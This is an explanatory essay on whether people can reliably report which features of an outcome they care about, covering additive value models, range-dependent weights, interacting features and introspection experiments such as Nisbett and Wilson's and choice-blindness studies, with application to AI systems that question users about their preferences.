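# Can people reliably say which features of an outcome they care about?

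## What a question about a single feature asks, and when it has an answer

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them. Decision analysts developed it as an interview technique for people facing a difficult choice, and AI systems now use it too. An AI that plans a holiday, drafts an email or steers a household robot has to work out which of many possible outcomes its user would like best. It can show the user two whole outcomes and ask which is better (a comparison), or it can ask about one feature of an outcome at a time.

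A feature is one describable aspect of an outcome, like the rent of a flat or the length of an AI's reply. Psychologists tend to call it an "attribute". A question about a single feature is a feature question, or in AI papers a "feature query". *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) notes that many leading chatbots now ask such questions when a user's request is vague. For example, a user who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree hasn't specified the kind of tree or the colour of the robot. The model can ask, or it can guess from what most people like, which works badly for anyone with unusual tastes. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs a simple questioner of this kind to ask one question per turn, offer graded answers such as "brief", "moderate" and "detailed", and leave out of the user's final profile any feature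 on which the user reports no strong preference.

Asking about a feature can be more efficient than asking for a comparison, because the answer applies to every outcome that has the feature, while a comparison directly settles only which of two outcomes is better. But the answer has to be true, and some of the most natural questions about features have no true answer until somebody supplies what the wording leaves out.

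### Five questions that sound alike

Someone looking for a flat could be asked several kinds of question about its features. A relevance question asks whether a feature matters to her at all ("Do you care which floor the flat is on?"). A direction question asks which way she wants it to go ("Would you prefer to be higher up or lower down?"). An importance question asks how much the feature matters to her in general ("How important is the rent to you?"). An attribution question asks which feature led her to make a particular choice ("Which feature made you take the flat on the canal over the one by the station?"). A trade-off question asks how much she would give up on one feature to gain on another ("How much more rent would you pay each month to save ten minutes on the way to work?").

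The trade-off question names two features, but it belongs here because it supplies what questions about relevance and direction lack. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the amount of gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another. Answers about relevance and direction don't contain that amount, however many of them there are. For example, knowing that a renter wants a low rent and a short commute doesn't help in choosing between a cheap flat far from the centre and an expensive one in it.

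People switch between these questions in ordinary speech, and researchers have done so too. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten methods that behavioural scientists most often use to measure an attribute's importance, and found a lack of validity among them. They think this is because importance has several dimensions and different methods measure different ones. Methods aimed at the same dimension did agree. So when two measures of "what matters" disagree, the person may have answered both correctly.

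*PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning by language models, distinguishes which features are relevant to a task, how much weight a user gives each, and what level of each the user wants. Two people asking for a medical explanation may both care about empathy and technical jargon but weigh them differently. The same person may also want different levels on different occasions, so an answer given in one context may not hold in another.

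### Value as a sum

The simplest account of how features combine into a preference treats overall value as a sum:

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a whole outcome, say one flat, and xᵢ is its level on feature i, say 850 euros of rent. The function vᵢ converts that level into a score, from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ measures how much the feature counts, and the weights add up to 1. A flat's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight, and she prefers the flat with the highest total.

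The scores need not rise in a straight line. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a hypothetical consultant renting an office. He would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 percent. If the share started at 78 percent, it would have to rise to 88 for him to accept the same five minutes. So eight points at the lower level are worth as much to him as ten points higher up. A series of such trade-off questions traces out the whole curve of vᵢ, much as one measures a rod by laying copies of a shorter rod along it.

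If value is additive, each of the five questions has a definite answer, and each answer is a different quantity. A feature is relevant if its weight is above zero. Its direction is whether vᵢ rises or falls as the feature increases, though for a feature like room temperature, which is best at a middle level, this depends on the starting point. Its importance is its weight. A trade-off is a pair of changes that leaves the total value unchanged.

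Which feature decides a choice depends on the two options as well as on the person. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car a driving style by showing people two trajectories and asking which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference". In their model, the best answer is the feature whose weight times the difference between the two options is largest. Suppose the flat-hunter values a minute of commuting at 10 euros a month. Offered 900 euros and 20 minutes against 800 euros and 40 minutes, she takes the first because of the commute. Offered 1,000 euros and 20 minutes against 800 euros and 30 minutes, she takes the second because of the rent. Her values are the same in both cases, so an AI that read either answer as a statement of general importance would be wrong about what decided the other choice.

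In that model, Basu and colleagues use the absolute size of the difference, so the "most responsible" feature can be one that counted against the option the person chose. She might take a flat that costs 100 euros more because the better commute and the extra space are each worth 60 euros to her. The formula then gives rent as the answer, though most people asked why they chose the flat would presumably not say "the rent". The paper mentions an alternative that counts only features favouring the chosen option, and the two versions amount to different questions.

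The key condition for adding up the values of separate features is preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made a standard tool of decision analysis in their 1976 textbook. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences over that group stay the same whatever levels the other features take. People rely on this condition whenever they speak about one feature in isolation. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping for furniture that "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better if everything else, such as height, wood and price, is equal.

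A sum needs more than this for each feature alone. It requires mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among any subset of the features do not depend on the levels of the others (*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*). The economist Gerard Debreu supplied the mathematics in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Suppose a person can rank all outcomes consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and at least three features make a difference to it. If every group of features is preferentially independent of the others, an additive value function represents the ranking, and it is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. This uniqueness justifies speaking of *the* weight of a feature. Without it, two analysts could assign the same person different weights over the same range, and both sets of weights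 could fit her preferences perfectly.

### "Which matters more?" needs a range

Even when value is additive, a question about a feature's importance can have no answer. The flat-hunter would pay 10 euros a month for each minute off her commute. In her town, rents run from 700 to 900 euros and commutes from 15 to 45 minutes. Going from the highest rent to the lowest is worth 200 euros to her, and going from the longest commute to the shortest is worth 30 × 10 = 300 euros. The two swings total 500 euros, so rent has a weight of 200/500 = 0.4 and commute a weight of 300/500 = 0.6.

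Then some luxury flats come on the market, and rents run from 700 to 1,300 euros. The swing in rent is now worth 600 euros and the swing in commute still 300, so the weights become 0.67 for rent and 0.33 for commuting. By these weights, rent now matters twice as much as commuting, which used to matter more. Yet she would still pay 10 euros to save a minute and would rank any two flats as before. With the old weights, saving a minute and saving ten euros each add 0.02 to the total (0.6/30 and 0.4 × 10/200). With the new weights, each adds about 0.011.

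So a weight depends on both the person and the range over which the feature varies. "Which matters more to you, rent or commute?" has no answer until someone specifies the ranges, as in "Would you rather have the rent cut from 900 to 700 euros, or the commute cut from 45 minutes to 15?" Relevance also depends on the range, since rent cannot matter to a choice among flats that all cost the same. Trade-off questions avoid this problem because they include the amounts, and attribution questions avoid it because the two options fix the differences.

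Suppose an AI overlooks this and applies the weights it learned in the first market, 0.4 and 0.6, to the second, with the rent scores stretched over the new 600-euro span. It then treats a minute of commuting as worth 30 euros a month, three times what she would pay, and recommends expensive flats in the centre, even though every answer she gave was correct. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, report that many analysts make a similar mistake by assessing weights from importance alone. The people answering the questions do little better. Fischer (1995) found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, and *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports adjustments smaller than the theory requires.

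### Two keys

Stating the range is still not enough if features interact. Say an AI is helping a homeowner clear out a drawer that holds two keys, one for her front door and one for her back door. Asked about either key alone, she would truthfully answer that she wouldn't much mind losing it, because she could use the other door. But if the AI throws away both keys, she can't get into her house.

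Suppose having both keys scores 100 for her, losing either one lowers the score to 98, and losing both lowers it to 0. An AI that adds up the separate losses would predict a score of 96 for losing both.

The assumption that fails here is mutual preferential independence, which requires that the exchange rate between one key and money not depend on the other key. If she has the other key, she might sell this one for 5 euros, but without it she might refuse 200. Each key taken alone is still preferentially independent of the other, because having it is better than lacking it whether or not she has the other. A question about the direction of her preference for either key therefore gets a sound answer. Analysts can miss this too. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) observes that some published applications cite preferential independence to justify an additive value function but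 never mention the accompanying assumptions about strength of preference.

Two gambles show the interaction. In the first, a coin toss decides whether she loses both keys or neither. In the second, it decides which key she loses. She has a 50 percent chance of losing each key in either gamble, so if her utility were a plain sum, she would value the gambles equally. With the numbers above, the first is worth 50 and the second 98, a difference that questions about one key at a time would not reveal.

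The same difficulty arises in robotics. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe an agent that asks which features of a house it may change while doing a task, such as whether it may dirty the carpet, move a box or leave a door open. For simplicity, they assume that the user can say whether each feature may be changed without considering the others. They also give the counterexample of a user who is happy for interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors are shut. That user can't say whether the agent may leave an interior door open without knowing whether the exterior doors are shut.

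Sometimes even the direction of a preference depends on another feature. In the dinner example that Boutilier and colleagues use to introduce CP-nets, the diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. She can answer "red or white?" only once she knows which soup comes with it. A CP-net (conditional preference network) stores preferences in this conditional form. For each feature, the person names the other features that could change her preference, then ranks the feature's levels for every combination of those other features' levels, all else being equal. The network stores these rankings in a table for that feature. The wine table has two rows, one per soup, and the soup table has one row because this diner prefers fish soup whatever the wine.

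CP-nets record the order of preferences but not their size. If the flat-hunter wants a low rent whatever the commute and a short commute whatever the rent, a CP-net doesn't determine whether a cheap flat far out beats an expensive one in the centre. It also wouldn't show that the two keys interact, because the preferred direction for one key never depends on the other. Both cases need a model that adds up numbers for groups of features. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) combines conditional tables with generalised additive independence, in which value is still a sum, but each term may cover several features and the same feature may appear in more than one term. The two keys then share one term with four entries, 100, 98, 98 and 0, and money can have its own term.

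Accounting for interactions between features takes more questions. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible outcomes. If value is additive, ten weights describe them all. If the features interact in five separate pairs, five tables of four entries each are needed, which is still manageable. If every feature interacts with every other, a person would have to evaluate whole outcomes, and questions about individual features would no longer be useful. Between those extremes, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) proposes asking about a few features at a time while holding the related ones at stated reference levels. An example of such a question is "Suppose the back-door key is already gone. Would you mind losing the front-door key?"

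Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors in decision analysis attribute almost all failures of independence to badly chosen attributes. On this view, the two keys were the wrong features, because the owner cares about being able to get in, and a question about that would have worked. The point is fair, and good analysts do restructure the list when they find an interaction. But they have to find it first, and the owner's two replies contain no hint that the keys belong together. An AI that starts with the wrong list and asks about each item separately can't learn from the answers that the list is wrong.

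### What would count as a valid answer

Researchers can't observe a person's true weights, so they rely on indirect tests. In most of these, they ask a person how much each feature matters, which gives the reported weights, and fit a statistical model to her choices or ratings, which gives the recovered weights. If she says commute matters most but her choices follow rent, her answer may still be right. People choose carelessly and give in to temptation. In many data sets, features also move together. If the large flats are always the expensive ones, a model can't separate her desire for space from her dislike of paying. The model may also be additive when her preferences are not.

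A stricter version tests predictions on choices that the researcher held out while fitting the model or questioning people. This guards against a model that only memorises noise, and it is the test closest to what an AI needs. But wrong weights can still predict well as long as new options resemble the old ones. The errors show only when an unusual option appears, such as a large flat at a low rent.

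Two other tests don't use the person's choices. The first is stability, or whether she gives the same answer next week. The second is invariance to wording, or whether she gives the same answer to a differently phrased question that should be equivalent. Failing either test is a problem because an AI cannot plan on an answer that depends on the day or the phrasing. Passing is weaker evidence, since a person can repeat the same mistake for years, and someone who calls every feature "very important" will do so under any wording. A changed answer is not always an error either. The person may have changed her mind, or one phrasing may have suggested a wider range of rents, in which case she should give a different weight.

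Endorsement on reflection is the most demanding standard. The researcher shows a person what her answers imply, or where they conflict with her choices, and asks what she stands by. Under this standard, the mistake may lie in her choices rather than her answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite an earlier observation that people often choose poorly because they pursue objectives that "would not be most critical to them upon reflection". But her judgment on reflection is still an answer to a question, so whoever arranges the reflection can influence it, and there is no further standard to check it against.

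The tests can also give conflicting results. A smoker's choices predict more smoking, but on reflection the smoker may want to stop. Whether the report "my health matters more to me" is false depends on whether the answer will be used to forecast what the smoker will buy or to act on the smoker's behalf.

### Four sources of error

Suppose the question was well posed and the answer still fails. There are at least four explanations, and they call for different remedies.

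A person may have a steady preference that shows in her choices and still be wrong about which feature produces it. Basu and colleagues describe an apparent case from their earlier work, in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did but actually wanted a more defensive one. A person can make this kind of error consistently, and asking her again more carefully will not correct it. Asking her to compare outcomes may work better, because she can choose between them without explaining her preference.

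Or she may have no settled preference to report. Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for those that people form while answering, so the way a question is asked shapes them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) looked at how common this is in a small study of clothes shopping. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference at once, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature, and 44 percent used all three responses. People went on to state a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation.

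Those percentages deserve some caution because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as formed if the participant typed anything into the answer box. That leaves open whether the preference would last until the next day, or whether different examples would have produced a different one. Their model also assumes that a preference never changes once formed, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The study does establish that a questioner who insists on an immediate answer will often be asking too early. In the researchers' shopping simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3 percent accuracy when it received the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to help a simulated user form them over five turns of conversation, model and user together found the right item 27.6 percent of the time.

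The features may also be described in the wrong terms. Park and colleagues suppose that a user may respond badly when asked whether an email should be "polite", yet readily say whether it should open with a salutation or go straight to the subject. She has a preference about the email, but not in the abstract terms of the question. The two keys are another example, as is any list that leaves out what she cares about. Her honesty and self-knowledge can't fix a list that somebody else drew up. In such cases, her answers are typically sincere and consistent but predict her choices poorly.

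Finally, the person may know what she wants but fail to communicate it. Zhang and colleagues note that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to specify everything, and may wrongly assume the machine has common sense about cats and vases. Leaving things out can even be rational. In the model of Park and colleagues, every question takes effort from the user, and a weak preference may not be worth stating. Information can also be lost when the questioner interprets the answer. "I don't have a strong preference" might mean that she is indifferent, that she has not thought about it, that she would need to see some examples, or that she does not mind so long as the other key is safe. The questioner in the cold-start paper is instructed to leave the feature out in all four cases.

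## Experiments in which researchers planted the cause of a judgment

It is hard to tell when someone is wrong about why she prefers something, because usually nobody else knows the real reason either. Psychologists address this by supplying one of the causes themselves. They change a single thing for a randomly chosen group of participants and leave it alone for the rest. Any difference between the two groups' judgments, beyond chance, comes from that change. The psychologists then ask the participants what influenced them, already knowing part of the answer.

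Suppose an estate agent bakes bread in a flat before half the viewings. People who smell the bread rate the flat 7 out of 10 on average, and the others rate it 6. If everyone who smelled the bread says it made no difference, at least some of them are wrong. The agent could also try something that turns out to have no effect, such as a vase of flowers, and see whether people say it raised their rating anyway.

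### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiments of this kind appear in a review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In a mock consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. A second survey, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right. The researchers discovered the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

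In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10 to 20 percent. Almost all could recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced their answers. Even these reports didn't match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

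People also credited features that had made little or no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Omitting a description of the baby's messy crib changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In a similar study, 55 percent of the people who watched a documentary with a power saw running in the corridor said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it hadn't. Most of those who watched with a badly focused projector correctly said the focus had made no difference.

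Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these experiments relied on theories that most people in their culture share about what would cause such a reaction, rather than looking back at their own thinking. By those theories, sheerness is a plausible reason to like a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on a table is not. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

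Norman Maier (1931) asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Some participants had seen him twirl a weight on a cord before he gave the swinging hint. The twirling helped nobody, but all of these participants credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

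The stockings experiment is more open to dispute. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that it did not show that anyone was mistaken, and they credit the argument to an earlier critique by Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers tend to inspect goods from left to right. If a shopper switches to the next pair whenever it is no worse than the last one, she will end up with the pair on the far right, because all the pairs are identical. She judged quality throughout, so "quality" is a true answer, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been influenced by the day of the week.

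This is a good defence of the shopper, but it doesn't make her answer much more useful. If she says she chose her pair because it was sheerer, she has named a difference that did not exist. An AI that believed her would look for sheerer stockings and would mispredict which pair she would take if someone rearranged the table. Her more general claim, that she cares about quality, could still be true.

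Newell and Shanks also criticize more broadly how researchers measure awareness. Drawing on earlier work, including that of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in 1980, they list four criteria for measuring it. Researchers should ask about information relevant to the decision, and they should ask during the decision or straight after it, before people forget. People should have the same cues in front of them when they answer as when they chose. Factors that did not affect the choice, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not distort the answer.

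Social pressure on participants' answers is a real difficulty for the 1977 studies. *Telling More Than We Can Know* concedes that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that readers of the novel may have gone along with what they thought the experimenter expected. Asking people how a paragraph affected them already hints that it did. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that the data as a whole do not hold up once such pressures are analyzed. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, accept that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think there is more evidence than Newell and Shanks suggest.

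### A warm teacher and a cold one

In the stockings study, the planted cause was position, which is not a feature of what a shopper takes home. A second study from the same year is closer to the questions an AI might ask, because participants rated features one at a time. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him play a friendly teacher who enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him play a cold teacher who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

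On an eight-point scale of liking, the teacher averaged 5.48 when warm and 3.18 when cold. The students then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group split about equally on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, while the great majority of the second group found it irritating.

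The researchers then asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold teacher tended to say that all three had made them like him less, getting the direction of influence backwards. One student insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance".

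To check whether the man simply looked nicer when he was being friendly, the researchers played the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. These students couldn't hear whether he softened his accent, so the result for accent is less certain. If his accent and manner really were unattractive, the students who saw the cold teacher could have been partly right that these features counted against him, but then the students who saw the warm teacher were mistaken in thinking they had not.

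The halo effect can make answers to questions about features misleading, because an opinion about one feature may really be an opinion about the whole. For example, a renter who dislikes a landlord may say that the kitchen was cramped. If a system then records "dislikes small kitchens", the record is false, and the system will wrongly use it to judge flats with other landlords.

### Could an outsider have guessed?

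If people explain themselves using shared theories, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a study that Nisbett and Wilson summarise. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

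The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each of the five facts had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her. The table shows how closely the participants' average reports matched the observers' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

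| Quality rated | Reports and observers' guesses | Reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what had shaped their ratings of intelligence. Their reports about the other three qualities were almost completely inaccurate, though they still resembled the observers' guesses. Even the accurate reports about intelligence don't show special self-knowledge, because the observers did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.98.

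These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact in the file. A correlation of −0.31, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8. Smith and Miller argue that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data from Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes.

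Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for a participant to observe. The effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between groups. Each participant read one file and rated one applicant, so she couldn't observe that difference, and the experimenters couldn't tell how the coffee had affected her. The detergent experiment has the same problem. If 10 percent of students give the expected word without a cue and 20 percent with one, then about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation. The objection is weaker when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Almost all the shoppers denied that position mattered, so some of those who denied it must have been affected by it.

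A French study suggests that accuracy depends on how people make the judgment. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students, using three of the five facts. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. The correlation between reported and real effects was 0.25 among those who formed an impression and 0.97 among those who memorised details.

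The two groups gave much the same reports, with a correlation of 0.85 between them, so the students who memorised the file were more accurate because their judgments differed, not because they were better at introspection. Students who had formed an impression tended to hold the car accident against the applicant, as if she had deserved it, and to like her more for spilling the coffee. Those who had memorised the file tended to think the accident would make her more sensitive to other people's problems, as common sense suggests. Beauvois and Cambon conclude that these students used their theories to make the judgment, so the same theories explained it correctly afterwards.

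An AI could therefore improve people's answers by having them go through the facts before they judge. But it might then learn about a more deliberate kind of judgment than the one they usually make. If someone usually chooses flats by the feeling she gets on walking in, her reasons for a choice she made from a list may be accurate for that choice but wrong for the flats she chooses in person.

### Defending a choice one never made

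To test individual explanations without comparing groups, Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden switched the photographs people had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it.

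Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. The total rose to no more than 26 percent when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed, including some who also pointed to photographs that had not been switched. Participants were no better at catching swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. They did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but even then they noticed at most 27 percent of swaps between dissimilar faces on the spot. Of the participants who never noticed a swap, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a trick. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

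Most people went on to give reasons. Some named a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had pointed to a blonde, so that feature can't have led to their choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Many answers, such as those that mentioned the nose or personality, were too general to match to one face. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that people had chosen.

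Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are invented too. The similarity doesn't establish that, but it does mean that a person or an AI asking someone why they chose something can't use the confidence or detail of the answer to tell whether it is true.

The same team had found the effect without card tricks in three earlier computer versions, where people caught 19 percent of swaps between abstract patterns, 32 percent between women's faces and 37 percent between men's faces. Eye-tracking in the last of these confirmed that people had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. Johansson, Hall and Sikström later reported that people often remembered the substituted picture as their own choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as continuing Nisbett and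 Wilson's work, which they think psychologists had cited endlessly but not built on. Other researchers have since used the method. *choice blindness in financial decision making* extends it to pensions and investments, and Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, uses it to study the brain.

Still, the photographs were an easy case for the experimenters because the faces in each pair were roughly matched for attractiveness, so many participants probably had only a slight preference, and the choice had no consequences. The explanations may also have described participants' general tastes accurately, even when they were wrong about the choice. Someone who chose a blonde and a moment later explains the choice by saying "because she has dark hair" has given a false answer to the attribution question, but the same words might have been a true answer to a question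 about his general tastes.

### Influences nobody thinks of

These experiments don't provide an error rate for feature questions in general. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they predicted effects no better than their participants did, which supports their view that everyone works from the same theories but doesn't make the situations typical. The influences that people missed were mostly a place on a table, a pair of words learned earlier or a cord that someone brushed against. Few people would list any of these as something they want from an outcome.

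Nisbett and Wilson expect people to answer accurately when the real influence comes easily to mind and is a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible candidates. They also accept that a person knows things an observer doesn't, such as what she was paying attention to and what she intended. If a flat-hunter decides in advance to reject anything over 900 euros and then turns down a flat at 950, the 1977 experiments give no reason to doubt her when she says it was the rent, because their participants had not set out to weigh any of the planted influences. Nisbett and Wilson also cite older studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose reported weights agreed at least partly with the weights inferred from their judgments. They attribute this to training, since both professions learn explicit rules about what should count.

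For Nisbett and Wilson, an answer that comes from a rule or a shared theory is not evidence of self-knowledge, even if it is correct. An AI has less reason than they do to care where a correct answer comes from, but it should care whether it could have guessed the answer without asking. In the study by Nisbett and Bellows, a question about intelligence would have got a correct answer, but a stranger could have given the same one. Asking a user which features she cares about is worth her time where she knows more about herself than an outsider does. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

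The *Rabbit, Run* result shows that people readily agree that a plausible feature mattered when it made no difference. An AI that goes through a list of sensible features asking "Does this matter to you?" will probably get too many yeses. There is little point in asking people about influences such as position. The AI can instead shuffle the order in which it shows flats or draft replies and see whether the choices change.

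## Experiments that compare reported weights with weights recovered from choices

Smith and Miller objected that nobody could tell what had influenced any particular participant. Researchers can avoid this problem by having each person make many choices between options that differ on several features. With enough choices, they can recover that person's weights and compare them with the weights the person reports. These experiments also use features that people expect to matter, like the size of a home or the length of a commute, so they come closer to the questions an AI would ask.

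### How choices yield weights

Researchers start by listing the features and the levels each can take. A computer then generates hypothetical flats by drawing each feature's level independently, so large flats are no more likely than small ones to be expensive. The participant makes many choices, each between two or three of these flats.

Suppose that in 100 pairs she chooses the flat with the shorter commute 80 times, the cheaper flat 65 times and the flat with the better kitchen 50 times. Because the features vary independently, a liking for low rents can't explain her apparent liking for short commutes. The kitchen doesn't seem to matter to her.

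A statistical model turns such a record into weights. The usual model assumes that value is additive and converts the difference between two flats' total values, v, into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

Here β measures how consistently her choices follow the totals. If flat A is worth 0.2 more than flat B and β is 10, the model predicts that she will take A 88 percent of the time. If β is 0, it predicts that she will take each flat half the time. A computer searches for the weights and the β that make her actual choices most probable.

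### Stockbrokers, pig judges and doctors

Psychologists first used this approach to study professional judgment, usually with ratings instead of choices. They called it policy capturing, where a person's "policy" is the way she combines information. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the level of another, as with the two keys. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed research on how people use information in judgments, a field that already had several hundred studies.

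*A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) cites that review, among others, for the widely accepted finding that people have rather poor insight into their own policies. In most of the studies, participants stated their weights, for example by dividing 100 points among the features, and researchers compared these with weights from a regression. People also report using more features than the regression reveals, which suggests that they overstate the minor ones. For example, a doctor might give ten points each to five symptoms when three of them made no measurable difference to her prescriptions.

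But as Beckstead points out, what counts as a measurable difference depends on how many cases the doctor judged. Many researchers counted a feature as used only if its weight was statistically significant, and with few cases, the weight of a feature that really influenced the doctor can easily fall short of significance. In one example with 30 cases and six features, a feature with a standardised weight of 0.295 was not significant. If that was its true weight, the test would miss it 58 percent of the time.

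An experiment with livestock judges shows how misleading such counts can be. Seven experts rated breeding pigs from written descriptions and from photographs. They seemed to use an average of 10.1 of the 11 features when each judged 128 descriptions, but only 0.9 when each made 16 ratings from photographs. Yet for nearly half of the combinations of judge and feature, the measured effect was larger with the photographs. So people who say they used a minor feature may be right even when the regression doesn't confirm it.

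People seem to know their weights better when they only have to recognise them than when they have to state them. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty (1989 and 1992), students judged a long series of cases and later tried to pick out the weights recovered from their own judgments from those of several other students. Seven of 11 succeeded in the first study and 35 of 77 in the second. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may have reasonable insight into their weights without knowing how to express it.

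Beckstead is wary of this result too. The students saw a zero wherever a feature had failed the significance test, and most of them said they had looked for the zeros. A looser test would have replaced some zeros with small numbers, which might have made the task harder. Still, a student who recognises her own weights by the zeros knows something about what she ignored, and that answers a relevance question, though she may not know how the other features rank.

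*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries et al., 2000) found a similar pattern among 32 British family doctors who had made prescribing decisions on 100 cases. Features the doctors called unimportant had no significant weight in their decisions, but neither did some of the features they called important. Their reports of what they ignored were therefore more reliable than their reports of what they used. About ten months later, the doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had computed from their decisions.

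### A hundred choices between homes

Another weakness of the older studies is that they assumed everyone adds up weighted features. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) allowed for three common shortcuts. A person might base the decision on one feature and ignore the rest. She might count some features equally and ignore the others. Or she might consider only which option is better on each feature, not by how much. The sensible combinations of these shortcuts, together with the full weighted sum, gave six possible methods. Only 40 percent of participants used the full sum.

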